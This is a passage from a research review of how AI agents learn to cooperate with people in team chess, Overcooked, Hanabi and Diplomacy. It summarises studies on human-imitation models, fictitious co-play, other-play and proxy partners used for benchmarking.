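All three agents did better in teams than Leela did, although they are weaker than Leela at ordinary chess. The expectation agent showed the largest contrast, scoring about 66 percent when its team played a team led by Leela but only about 14 percent when it played Leela without partners. By Elo's formula, these scores correspond to a lead of about 115 points and a deficit of about 315.

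The games without partners serve as a control. They rule out the possibility that the agent's team won because the agent had become a stronger chess player. The weak partners can't explain the win either, since Leela had one too.

Weakness alone probably doesn't explain why the agents do better in teams, even if weaker engines play simpler moves. In the coin-flip version, the strong partner makes about half of the team's moves. An agent that played these moves worse, without making the game easier for its partner or harder for its opponents, would lose in teams as well. The coin flips might favour one team in a single game, but this evens out over many games. The agents also beat Leela's teams in hand and brain, which involves no coin.

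### Helping the partner and tricking the opponent

Hamade and colleagues found that the agents gained their advantage both by helping their own partner avoid mistakes and by leading the other team's weak player to make mistakes.

Both effects follow from the same calculation. Suppose a quiet move wins 55 percent of the time however the opponents reply. A riskier move wins 50 percent of the time if they find the only good defence and 80 percent if they miss it. The strong opponent always finds the defence, and the weak one finds it 30 percent of the time. If each is equally likely to reply, the riskier move is worth

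0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.80) = 0.605

An engine that assumes perfect replies would play the quiet move, while an agent that knows about the weak opponent would set the trap.

The score of 66 percent combines the effect of helping the partner with the effect of trapping the weak opponent. Only the first is cooperation, so the score overstates how much the agent helps its partner. An agent that won only through traps would have no advantage over other agents at cooking with a partner, where there is no weak opponent to trick.

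There is strong evidence that engines can induce people to make mistakes. In odds chess, the engine starts without one of its pieces, such as a knight, a rook or the queen. It would normally lose against perfect play, so it has to steer the game towards positions in which people go wrong. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), versions of Leela built for odds chess had played over a million online games by December 2025. They were beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games that Leela started without a rook. To break even in blitz against Leela without its queen, a person had to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster.

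These engines also show that more search can make a program worse against people. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the odds engines improved with more search only up to around 800 positions per move when Leela played without its queen, and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, they began to play like engines meant for ordinary chess. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, explains that the engine would "refute its best ideas". It would search deeply enough to find the defence to its own trap and then reject the trap, even though a person would probably have missed the defence. A change to the search method that addressed this problem raised the engines' rating against people by 150 points.

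The LessWrong post also states, with some uncertainty, that the developers trained Leela's odds networks against Maia networks. If so, what a program learns about mistakes from imitation models applies to real people well enough to win games against grandmasters. This is evidence that a program can trick people, but it doesn't show that one can help them equally well.

### When the partner is not the expected one

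An agent that plans around its partner can choose the worse move if it misjudges the partner's skill. In the coin-flip example, move B is worth 0.695 and move A is worth 0.60 + 0.30p, where p is the chance that the weak partner finds the right follow-up to A, so A is better when p is above about 0.32. An agent that expects p to be 0.2 will choose B. If p is actually 0.4, A is worth 0.72, and the team loses 2.5 percentage points because the agent chose B.

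Overestimating the partner can lead to a larger loss. An agent that expects p to be 0.4 will choose A, but if p is really 0.1, A is worth only 0.63, which is 6.5 points less than B. The losses from the two kinds of error differ because B is almost equally good with any partner. B is worth at least 0.675 even if the weak partner never finds the follow-up, so an agent unsure about its partner has a reason to prefer such moves.

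An agent needs to know more than its partner's rating to choose moves the partner can follow, because two partners with the same rating can make different mistakes, especially if one is a person and the other a weakened engine. An agent adjusted to one could leave the other in positions it can't handle.

The main objection to applying the team results to people is that the weak partners were Maia models. An agent that plans with a Maia model has an exact description of a Maia partner, but no such description exists for a person. Even the best current models predict only a little over half of people's moves, although an agent mostly needs to estimate how likely serious mistakes are, not predict the exact move.

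People also interpret what their partner does. When a strong brain says "knight", a Maia hand chooses among its usual knight moves, but a person may wonder why the brain wants a knight move and search until they find a good one. The brilliant knight move in the earlier example would then have much more than a 30 percent chance of being played, and "knight" might be the right choice after all.

Team play may also lead to positions that rarely occur between people, where Maia might no longer play like a person. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested this with a team that played against Stockfish by choosing at random between the moves Maia and Leela recommended. Maia still showed most of the human tendencies tested, such as castling more often than Leela and preferring captures and checks, but not people's supposed reluctance to move pieces backwards. This is reassuring about Maia's general style,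 although the test compared Maia with Leela, not with people in the same positions.

### Moves that people can follow up

Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work. The closest later test is in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), which studies an assistant that may replace one of a player's moves before the player continues alone. The assistant should choose the move with the highest expected result given how the player is likely to continue, which may differ from the best move under perfect play.

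To estimate that result, they trained a network on 256 million Lichess positions to predict people's moves and the outcomes of their games, with the player's rating as an input. In simulated games, playing the move with the best predicted outcome instead of Stockfish's move raised the win rate of 800-rated players by over 2 percentage points. For 2,400-rated players, the advantage was only about 0.3 points, as one would expect if strong players can usually carry out Stockfish's plans.

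Confirming such small differences with people could take tens of thousands of games. Narayanan and colleagues therefore selected 100 positions in which their model predicted that the human-aware method's move would have an advantage of at least 20 points over both Stockfish's move and a typical player's move. They recruited 20 players, who played 600 games from these positions. Each game began just after a move from Stockfish, the human-aware method or human play.

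For players rated below 2,000, the human-aware moves led to significantly better results than either alternative, with an advantage of more than 35 points at the lowest level. For the strongest players, the human-aware moves did no better than Stockfish's, although the model had predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for them too. The model seems to have underestimated how well strong players follow up an engine's move, a kind of mismatch that makes an agent too cautious.

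The selected positions show that the effect exists, but not how large it is in ordinary games. The researchers chose positions with large predicted gaps, so they probably included some where the model's prediction was too high. The players' opponent was the same model of human play, so some human-aware moves may have worked by leading the opponent into mistakes. As with the team games, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from this and how much from helping the player.

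The study also tests skill-compatible partners only partially, because the assistant moves just once. In simulations with repeated help, the human-aware method still beat Stockfish's moves for 800-rated players when the assistant made up to half of the moves, but for 2,400-rated players only when it made up to about 5 percent. The method assumes that the player will receive no further help, which becomes less accurate as the assistant moves more often. An agent for coin-flip chess has to account for its own later moves as well as its partner's.

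INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes another experiment, in which about 300 people from 55 countries played games. At certain critical moments, the players saw an engine's best move, saw only a warning that the decision was important, or received no help. Both kinds of help were better than none. Seeing the best move improved that decision more than a warning did, but the players then took longer and made more mistakes on the following moves. A warning improved both the decision and the play that followed.

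The researchers attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort, and one participant admitted getting lazy. The players may also have reached positions they did not understand, as with move A in the coin-flip example. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Laziness is a less likely explanation for Narayanan and colleagues' results, because their players took over after the chosen move in all three conditions.

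### Sharing a decision with an AI

In hand and brain, the strong partner limits the weak partner's options without choosing the move. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar division of work outside chess. In the study, 1,600 people played a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire could then spread from the others. An AI agent scored the burning tiles and let the player choose only among those with scores close to the best.

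How close a score had to be was adjustable, from a setting that gave the player no choice to one that allowed any burning tile. The best results came from a narrow range of options, with a cutoff of about a tenth of the distance between the highest and lowest scores. Measured by the number of tiles that caught fire, people with this support did about 30 percent better than people alone and 2.3 percent better than the AI agent alone.

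Straitouri and colleagues found which cutoff worked best by trying many with real players. The AI agent had no model of human decisions, which suggests that a program can learn how much freedom to leave people without predicting their individual choices. But finding the cutoff took thousands of games with people, and it was the same in every situation. A program with a model of its partner could, in principle, leave more freedom in positions where the partner is reliable.

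*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of hand and brain in which 21 players, rated from 400 to 2,200, were each paired with a Maia model set to 1,500. Before every move, the player chose whether to be the hand or the brain. The players knew that their teammate was an AI but not how strong it was. They chose the two roles almost equally often, acting as the hand on 609 of 1,167 moves.

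In interviews, many players said they chose their role based on the mistakes they expected. Some chose to be the hand when there were too many possible moves, so that the AI would narrow them down. Others chose to be the brain to limit the damage the AI could do. One player did this after an early AI move lost a knight. These players did informally what the expectation agent does by calculation, but they had to learn about their partner during a single game.

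The players did not always divide the work well. By Stockfish's evaluation, a player's next move after switching roles lost about 29 percent more value than when the player kept the same role. Switching may have distracted the players, or they may have switched when they were already confused, so the comparison does not show that switching caused the worse moves.

The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4 against computer opponents rated close to the human player. It is hard to tell from these results whether the partnership helped, because the players did not play comparable games alone. For a player rated 400, a 1,500-rated teammate is also much stronger than the opponent. Maia was a human-like teammate with no method for adapting to its partner, so the experiment doesn't test a skill-compatible agent.

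It does show a problem that such an agent would face. On average, players rated their trust in their teammate at 3 out of 6 and their sense of being part of a team at 2.4. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, an account of an earlier stage with eight players, lists mismatched intentions and a lack of feedback from the AI among the reasons for the weak sense of teamwork. One player in the larger study became convinced that the AI was deliberately playing worse as the game went on. A skill-compatible agent does pass over stronger moves on purpose, and a partner who notices this without knowing the reason could easily think the agent is sabotaging the game when it is trying to help.

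## Cooperating with people in Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy

An AI learns to cooperate by practising with a partner, and how well it later works with people depends largely on which partner it had. Let S(π, ρ) be the expected team score when one player follows policy π and the other follows policy ρ. Self-play searches for the policy with the highest S(π, π), so it favours agents that work well with copies of themselves. Researchers who have records of human games can instead train a model h to imitate people and search for the policy with the highest S(π, h), which is called a best response to h. Other researchers use no human data and have the agent practise with many artificial partners, hoping that these vary enough to prepare it for anyone.

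### Practising with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues trained best responses to human models for their cooking game in 2019. The two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Five kitchens test different kinds of coordination:

- In Cramped Room, the cooks mainly have to stay out of each other's way.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup.
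- Coordination Ring is the ring-shaped kitchen in which cooks who walk in opposite directions collide.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, it pays to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

Because they had so few recorded games, the researchers gave the imitation model a short list of hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion, instead of the full layout. They then trained the agent with this model as the second cook. In most kitchens this failed at first, because the model was competent and the agent learned to leave all the work to it. So the researchers began with self-play, pairing the agent with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the imitation model.

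Sixty people each played with one of three kinds of agent. In three kitchens, the best-response agent scored higher than both the self-play agent and an agent trained in a small population, and in the others it scored about as well as the better of those two. In some kitchens, people scored significantly more with it than pairs of people had scored together, which would have been unlikely with an agent that only copied people.

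The best response was also more flexible. In Asymmetric Advantages it used both pots, whereas self-play agents used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring it kept to its route when carrying a plate to fetch soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

The statistical evidence is a little weaker than the main result suggests. The researchers excluded 41 games. Some were broken off or idle, and in many others people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out where it would fail. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

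The method's main weakness is that an imitation model is trained only on situations that people reached with each other. A learning agent plays differently and soon leads the model into unfamiliar situations, where its predictions may be little better than guesses. Some of the models got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck model move at random. In the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts, the models were poor and the agents trained with them did less well.

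One agent planned ahead instead of learning by trial and error. It cooperated well when it planned using the exact model that would be its partner in the test. When it planned using the model trained on the other half of the same human games, the two cooks often repeated the same useless moves until time ran out. The researchers had made both models always choose their most likely action to reduce the computation needed for planning, so neither model could break the loop by chance.

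Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model had helped only because it was more erratic than a self-play copy and so exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, because training in a population had not helped. But that population had only three agents, all trained together, so it was a weak test of training with varied partners. The researchers conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the performance that self-play agents lose when they play with people.

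### Fictitious co-play

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried a much larger and more varied set of partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages. They first trained 32 self-play agents separately. Each agent started with different random parameters, so the agents could develop different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right. The researchers saved each agent three times: before any training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners, from beginners to experts, without extra training.

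In the second stage, a new agent learned to score as highly as possible on average with these partners:

maximise the average of S(π, p) over all partners p

The partners no longer learned during this stage, so the new agent had to adapt to them. It could observe a partner for a while and adjust because its network had a memory.

The table shows how many soups the team delivered per game when the agent was paired with partners it had never played with. The human model in the first row was built from recorded games.

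| Partner in the test | All three stages | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained, with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-imitation model | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Practising with partners of different strengths mattered most. An agent that had practised only with experts delivered less than half as many soups with the human model as one that had also practised with weaker partners, even though the 32 experts had different habits. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks made up for part of the loss, but did not help once weaker partners were included.

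Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with every type of agent. Agents trained with fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than those trained with self-play, with population training or as a best response to a human model. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agents as partners.

This was good evidence that human data is not necessary in these kitchens, but weaker evidence that it is not useful, because the rival human model was trained on half of just five recorded games per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many. Despite the smaller dataset, the newer human models outperformed the earlier ones in three kitchens and did worse in two. Still, a best response to a model trained on thousands of games might have done much better.

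Fictitious co-play also leaves an agent unprepared for people who care about something other than points, because all its practice partners, skilled or half-skilled, are trying to earn points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup, so the practice partners all learn to make onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent ruins it. The paper adds practice partners that have their own preferences, even when following them lowers the score.

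Another way to widen the range is to train partners to have incompatible habits. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) trained each new partner to score well with its own copy but badly with the partners already in the set. On its own, this goal rewards sabotage, because an agent can keep its score with others low by refusing to work whenever it detects an unfamiliar partner. The researchers added training that discouraged this. In their Overcooked study, people averaged 3.25 points with an expert human partner and scored significantly more only with the researchers' agent. They also found that people followed several different conventions. The most ordinary one, learned by plain self-play, suited only half of the situations in which conventions mattered.

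### Hanabi and the problem of hidden signals

In the card game Hanabi, a misunderstanding can stay hidden until it ruins the game, whereas in Overcooked a person can see when a partner is going the wrong way. Hanabi players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Hints are limited, and each one points out all of a player's cards of one colour or one number. A perfect game scores 25. Under the rules used in most AI research, three wrongly played cards end the game with a score of 0.

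Since hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of self-play agents that use a "blue" hint to mean "play your leftmost card".

Other-play, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, removes signals of this kind. It relies on the fact that the five colours are interchangeable. They can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways without changing the game. During training, each agent plays with a copy of itself whose colours have been shuffled at random:

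maximise the average of S(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ

Here φ(π) is the same policy with its colours relabelled. If one player uses "blue" as a secret signal, the other may use "green" for the same signal, so it fails in most training games and the agent stops using it.

A game with ten levers shows why other-play helps agents cooperate with strangers. Two players each pull a lever, and they score its value only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play agents usually settle on one of the nine, but two agents from separate training runs will choose the same one only a ninth of the time, so they average 0.11 points. Other-play treats the nine equal levers as interchangeable and chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only distinct one, which scores 0.9 with any partner who reasons the same way.

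Other-play therefore assumes that partners will not use an arbitrary difference between equivalent options as a signal, but they may still use conventions based on real differences, such as the number on a card or how recently a player drew it. The method also requires knowing the game's symmetries, which are the changes that leave the game the same. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method for learning them, including transformations that do more than change labels. Agents trained with 11 learned transformations averaged 23.59 points when paired with transformed copies. They averaged 23.34 after the researchers transformed the agents themselves, so the transformations preserve almost all of an agent's skill.

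*Off-Belief Learning* (2021), from largely the same group as other-play, goes further and removes hidden meanings. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. But the agent assumes that both players will act well from then on.

Suppose a game of Hanabi has just begun and an agent's partner points out a red card in the agent's hand. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. If the agent can see no other red cards, the chance that this one is a playable 1 is three in ten, so it should not play the card. If the partner points out a 1 instead, the card is certainly playable, whatever its colour. Two agents that reason this way will both prefer the second hint, without having to know each other's habits.

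Researchers can then repeat the training, with the agent now interpreting past hints as if they came from the policy learned in the previous round. Since that policy gives useful hints, the agent can also infer from a hint that the card matters. Hints regain meanings beyond the literal ones, but these meanings develop from the literal ones in a fixed order instead of by accident. For a given starting policy, the procedure has only one solution, so separately trained agents should end up with compatible play. Cui and colleagues used a simpler method to build a similar series of levels, training each level as a partner for the level below and all levels at once. Their agents were competitive with earlier methods, including when paired with a model of human play.

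Other-play and off-belief learning both make AI agents compatible with one another by assuming that partners reason the same way, but people may not. A group of experienced players can share a convention that no one could derive from the rules, such as that a hint about several cards always refers to the newest. Other-play might reach the same convention or a different one, and off-belief learning would at first take the hint literally. An agent can find out what such a group means only by looking at its games, asking, or learning during play.

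### Recent tests with people

Researchers now use fictitious co-play, other-play and off-belief learning mostly as baselines and as components of other methods. Newer methods also aim to produce more varied partners, or to recognise what sort of partner the agent has. Several research groups tested their newer methods with people in 2025 and 2026, nearly all in versions of Overcooked.

Some of this work builds on GAMMA, a method Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. A network learns to compress a partner's recorded play into a few numbers and to reproduce the play from them. By choosing new numbers, researchers can generate partners that lie between those in the original set. They can train the network on artificial partners, on human games, or on artificial partners first and then human games.

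Li, Shi and colleagues (November 2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, used the same kind of network to recognise partners during a game. They grouped the compressed descriptions into types, 11 in one kitchen, and trained an agent to work with each. The training partners were 24 agents with different preferences, for example for or against washing plates. In play, the agent keeps a weight for each type. After every action by the partner, it multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that this type would have taken the action, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then shares out a fraction α of the total equally among all K types:

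new weight = (1 − α) × rescaled weight + α/K

The researchers used η = 0.2 and α = 0.4. Suppose there are only two types, with equal weights, and the partner takes an action that has probability 0.8 under one and 0.1 under the other. The first step changes the weights to 0.60 and 0.40, and sharing brings them back to 0.56 and 0.44. The agent acts on the type with the larger weight. Sharing keeps both weights in this example from falling below 0.2. Without it, a long run of evidence could push a type's weight so close to zero that the agent would be slow to notice a change of plan. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, an agent without sharing failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

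Li and colleagues recruited 119 people, who each played four-minute games with this agent, a GAMMA agent and an ordinary best response to the same 24 partners. People scored significantly more with the new agent than with either of the others. With unfamiliar AI partners in an open kitchen, it scored 842 points, compared with 574 for GAMMA and 470 for the best response. But in a kitchen where each cook depended on the other, it scored only 57 points and the best response 79. The researchers think practising with many ineffective partners left their agent too few successes to learn from. They slowed all agents to human speed, so the results reflect coordination more than quick reactions.

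In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (May 2026) create varied partners by penalising particular situations in the game. They pick a recorded situation, such as a cook standing in a particular passage, and subtract points whenever the game comes close to it. A partner trained under this penalty learns to reach the same goal by another route. Penalising different situations produces partners with different but still sensible habits. The main agent then practises partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, and is never told what they are avoiding.

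Blocking an essential step, such as picking up a plate, would produce useless partners. The method therefore estimates the loss in value from each block, ΔV, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). Training starts with β = 0, which makes every block equally likely, and ends with β = 1. At that point, a block with a ΔV 3 units higher than another's is about a twentieth as likely to be chosen.

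In Kang and colleagues' study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, with seven types of agent in all five of the standard kitchens. The new agent scored highest in every kitchen and had the fewest collisions per delivery. Its teams delivered an average of 2.9 soups per game across the kitchens. Among the other methods with reported counts, the best averaged 2.6. That method mixes random actions into the practice partner's play and predicts the partner's next action. Fictitious co-play and GAMMA both averaged 1.4, and plain self-play averaged 1.2. The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers tuned their own method's settings separately for each kitchen.

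Sheng and Paleja (May 2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that an agent should steer the team towards good habits as well as tolerate many kinds of partner. They reward their agent for actions that make a teammate more likely to respond usefully, and for moving the game towards patterns seen in high-scoring teams. Ten people each played with an AI, and another twenty played in pairs with one. In a kitchen that required a long chain of handovers, single players averaged 251 points with the new agent, 217 with an earlier method that maximises partner diversity and 174 with GAMMA. Pairs in a three-cook version of Forced Coordination averaged 479, 435 and 423 with the same three agents. The new agent's leads over the other two in these two kitchens were the only significant differences in twelve comparisons. The game waited for every player to choose an action, so nobody had to react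 quickly.

The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which varied both partners and kitchens, is the most relevant to the 2019 suggestion that varied situations might be enough. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions. When the partner was new as well, they scored only about half as much as agents that had also practised with varied partners. Varying the positions alone had not stopped them from developing habits that new partners didn't share.

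The new agent achieved its lead with the 73 participants, described earlier, in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens where it had never trained, while four of its five rivals had trained in the kitchen used for the test. People also found the new agent the most adaptable and the least frustrating. The researchers could extract the agent's estimate of its partner's skill from its internal state, and for human partners this estimate loosely matched the experience they reported with the game.

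The agent also acted on such estimates. In one situation, the nearest pot held one onion and a more distant pot held two. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot, apparently relying on the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it walked to the fuller pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. This behaviour resembles the choice of safer moves in team chess, but the agent learned it without any model of people.

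No one has yet tested all of these new agents against one another, and the rankings of the older methods vary between studies. Fictitious co-play clearly beat self-play in 2021 when paired with people, but it was barely ahead in the study by Kang and colleagues, who built and trained it differently. None of the four recent studies with people included an agent trained on human games. They show that training with artificial partners can now prepare an agent to play well with strangers in small kitchens. Liang and colleagues report that human data can improve such agents further, because steering the generated partners towards a small set of human games improved results with people.

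### Diplomacy

Human data has played a larger part in work on Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Two equally strong armies block each other, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Players rely partly on habit to decide whom to support, when to turn on an ally and how to punish betrayal. Seven copies of a self-play agent can develop habits that work among themselves but no group of people shares. If one of these agents then plays with six people, it will offer support when they don't expect it and rely on them for support they don't give.

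*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. The same approach had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, however, DORA's strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had started from human data.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans each turn with a variant of piKL-hedge, the search method that penalises departures from a human-imitation model, and trains its networks on the results. A weak penalty produces strong play but unrealistic expectations of other players, while a strong one makes the expectations more realistic but the play weaker. So the variant selects the agent's own orders under a weak penalty, but assumes that the other players' penalties vary and that many of them will play much as people usually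 do.

Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 2022 tournament of 200 games without communication. Each game had one AI agent and six people, drawn from a group of 62 that ranged from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they came first and third on an Elo-type rating. DORA, which learned by self-play alone, and a best response to a human-imitation model both ranked below them. So in this game, combining self-play with a model of people worked better than self-play alone or adapting to a fixed model of people.

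Cicero, which Meta's Diplomacy team described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), also negotiates in English. Its planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do, and again stays close to human play. It then chooses Cicero's planned orders and the desired orders for its partner. A language model trained on messages from human games writes messages to fit these plans, and filters remove nonsensical or strategically harmful ones.

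Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was an AI. It averaged 25.8 percent of the available points, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game. Seven players share the points in each game, so equally strong players would average 14.3 percent. Cicero scored 1.8 times that, which is a fairer measure of its lead than the comparison with its opponents, because Cicero's own points lowered their average.

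These results show that Cicero could win people's cooperation when it needed it, but not that its allies benefited, since Diplomacy rewards a player for using allies and then overtaking them. The league also did not include a version of Cicero trained without human data. Such a version could hardly have negotiated with people, since self-play alone would not have taught it English.

### When human data helps

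The kitchens themselves differ greatly in how much an agent needs to know about its partner. Kang and colleagues paired self-play agents with their own copies and then with agents from separate training runs of the same method:

| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its copy | Self-play agents from different runs | State-blocking agents from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 493 |
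| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 160 |

In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents work as well with agents from other training runs as with copies of themselves, so there is almost no coordination problem. In Coordination Ring, pairing agents from different runs lowers the score from 287 to 41 points, or from about fourteen soups to two, because there are several good ways to share the kitchen and each run settles on one. State blocking removes this loss without human data. These results all come from pairing AI agents with each other, though, and a kitchen that is easy for them may still cause trouble with people. The self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues had problems with people even in Asymmetric Advantages, where they waited at the wrong pot.

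The ring-shaped kitchen from the start of the report makes it possible to estimate what human data adds. Two cooks deliver ten soups if they walk the same way round and two if they do not. Suppose that an agent notices its partner's direction and adapts after a fraction t of the game. Starting in the wrong direction then costs 8t soups. Without data, the agent starts wrong half the time. If records show that a share q of people walk clockwise, with q above one half, it can start clockwise and be wrong in only 1 − q of games. The data is therefore worth

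8t × (q − ½) soups per game

If 90 percent of people walk clockwise and the agent needs half the game to adapt, the data is worth 1.6 soups. If the agent adapts within a tenth of the game, the value drops to 0.32 soups. If people are evenly split, knowing the average doesn't help, although records of play might still help the agent read a person's movements. If there were only one good way to share the kitchen, a capable agent would find it without any data.

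Human data should therefore help most where people share a strong convention, where there are several workable ways to coordinate, and where there is little time to find out which one a partner is using. The estimate leaves out people's own adaptation, which makes the data less valuable in long games with a patient partner. It also treats the harm from a wrong start as temporary. In Hanabi, three misread hints can end the game, and in Diplomacy an early misunderstanding can lose the agent an alliance, so the agent may have no chance to use what it has learned about its partner.

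## Human-like models as test partners

Researchers often test a cooperative agent with a human-imitation model, or human proxy, before or instead of testing it with people, mainly because this is cheap. Suppose scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 6 points. An average over 20 games then has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is too large to distinguish most methods. Over 1,000 games, the standard error falls to 0.19. Few studies can pay people to play 1,000 games with every agent, but a proxy can play that many, and other laboratories can repeat the test with exactly the same partner. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), which tests ways of training human models for Overcooked, gives another reason for using a proxy. People adapt to an agent by different amounts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one change in training.

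Many human-like models used as test partners are built from little data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) built models for four new Overcooked kitchens, using 28 to 31 human games per kitchen. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared games played by such models with games played by people and found that the models covered only part of the range of human play.

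### The Hanabi challenge

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built proxies from far more data for the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a public Hanabi benchmark. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, whose players follow the H-group conventions. These conventions are a published collection of strategies for giving and reading hints, which players learn and combine as they improve.

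The researchers first trained plain imitation models, or clones, to predict each player's next action from everything that player had seen and done in the game. The clones predicted actions well but played badly. Two copies of a two-player clone scored zero in 11 to 18 percent of games, and three copies of a three-player clone scored zero in 66 to 76 percent. This happened because one odd move led them into situations that the recordings did not cover.

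The researchers then continued training each clone by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original:

L = (1 − λ) L_self-play + λ KL(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

L_self-play is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the score rises, and λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. The penalty has the same direction as the one in tree search, so it is large when the proxy stops taking an action that the clone sometimes takes. If the clone takes an action 10 percent of the time and the proxy only 0.1 percent, that action adds 0.1 × ln(100), or 0.46, to the divergence. The same action would add almost nothing if the two policies were swapped in the formula.

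This produced two proxies for each number of players. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.9 and 21.2. All four scored zero in at most 0.34 percent of games. The people in the recordings averaged about 23 in both the two-player and three-player games, so the three-player proxies are somewhat weaker than the people they imitate.

### Checks for human-likeness

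The self-play stage could have replaced human habits with private ones, so Dizdarević and colleagues ran several checks, one of which paired the proxies with the clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with its own copies but 18.9 when two proxies took the other seats. An agent that started from the same clone but trained without the penalty scored only 6.9 with the proxies, so the penalty preserved something the clone had learned from people.

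They also tested how well the proxies predict human actions in games held out from training. The proxies kept much of the clones' accuracy. In two-player games they reached 63 percent, compared with 67 percent for the clones, and in three-player games 44 percent, compared with 51.

Two statistics on whole games were nearly the same for people and the proxies. The share of a card's two attributes, colour and number, that players knew when they played it averaged 0.44 in the two-player recordings and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. When they could give a hint, people did so 47 percent of the time and the proxies 45 and 48 percent. The researchers also went through one game move by move and judged that 88 percent of the moves followed the conventions.

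None of these checks involved a person. The clones and the proxies learned from the same recordings, so if the clones missed a human habit, pairing the two would not reveal it. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation would be to compare how people play with the proxies and how they play with other people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) shows that such a comparison is feasible. In one of its studies, 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two AI agents.

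### What the challenge measures

Entrants may train on 3,079 released games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The dataset is deliberately small because the challenge is meant to reward methods that need little human data. The proxies stay on the organisers' server. Entrants register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games for each number of players, so they can't tune an agent to the proxies by trial and error. An optional second part measures how well the agent predicts people's actions in unseen games.

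The organisers' own baselines had these average scores, out of 25:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
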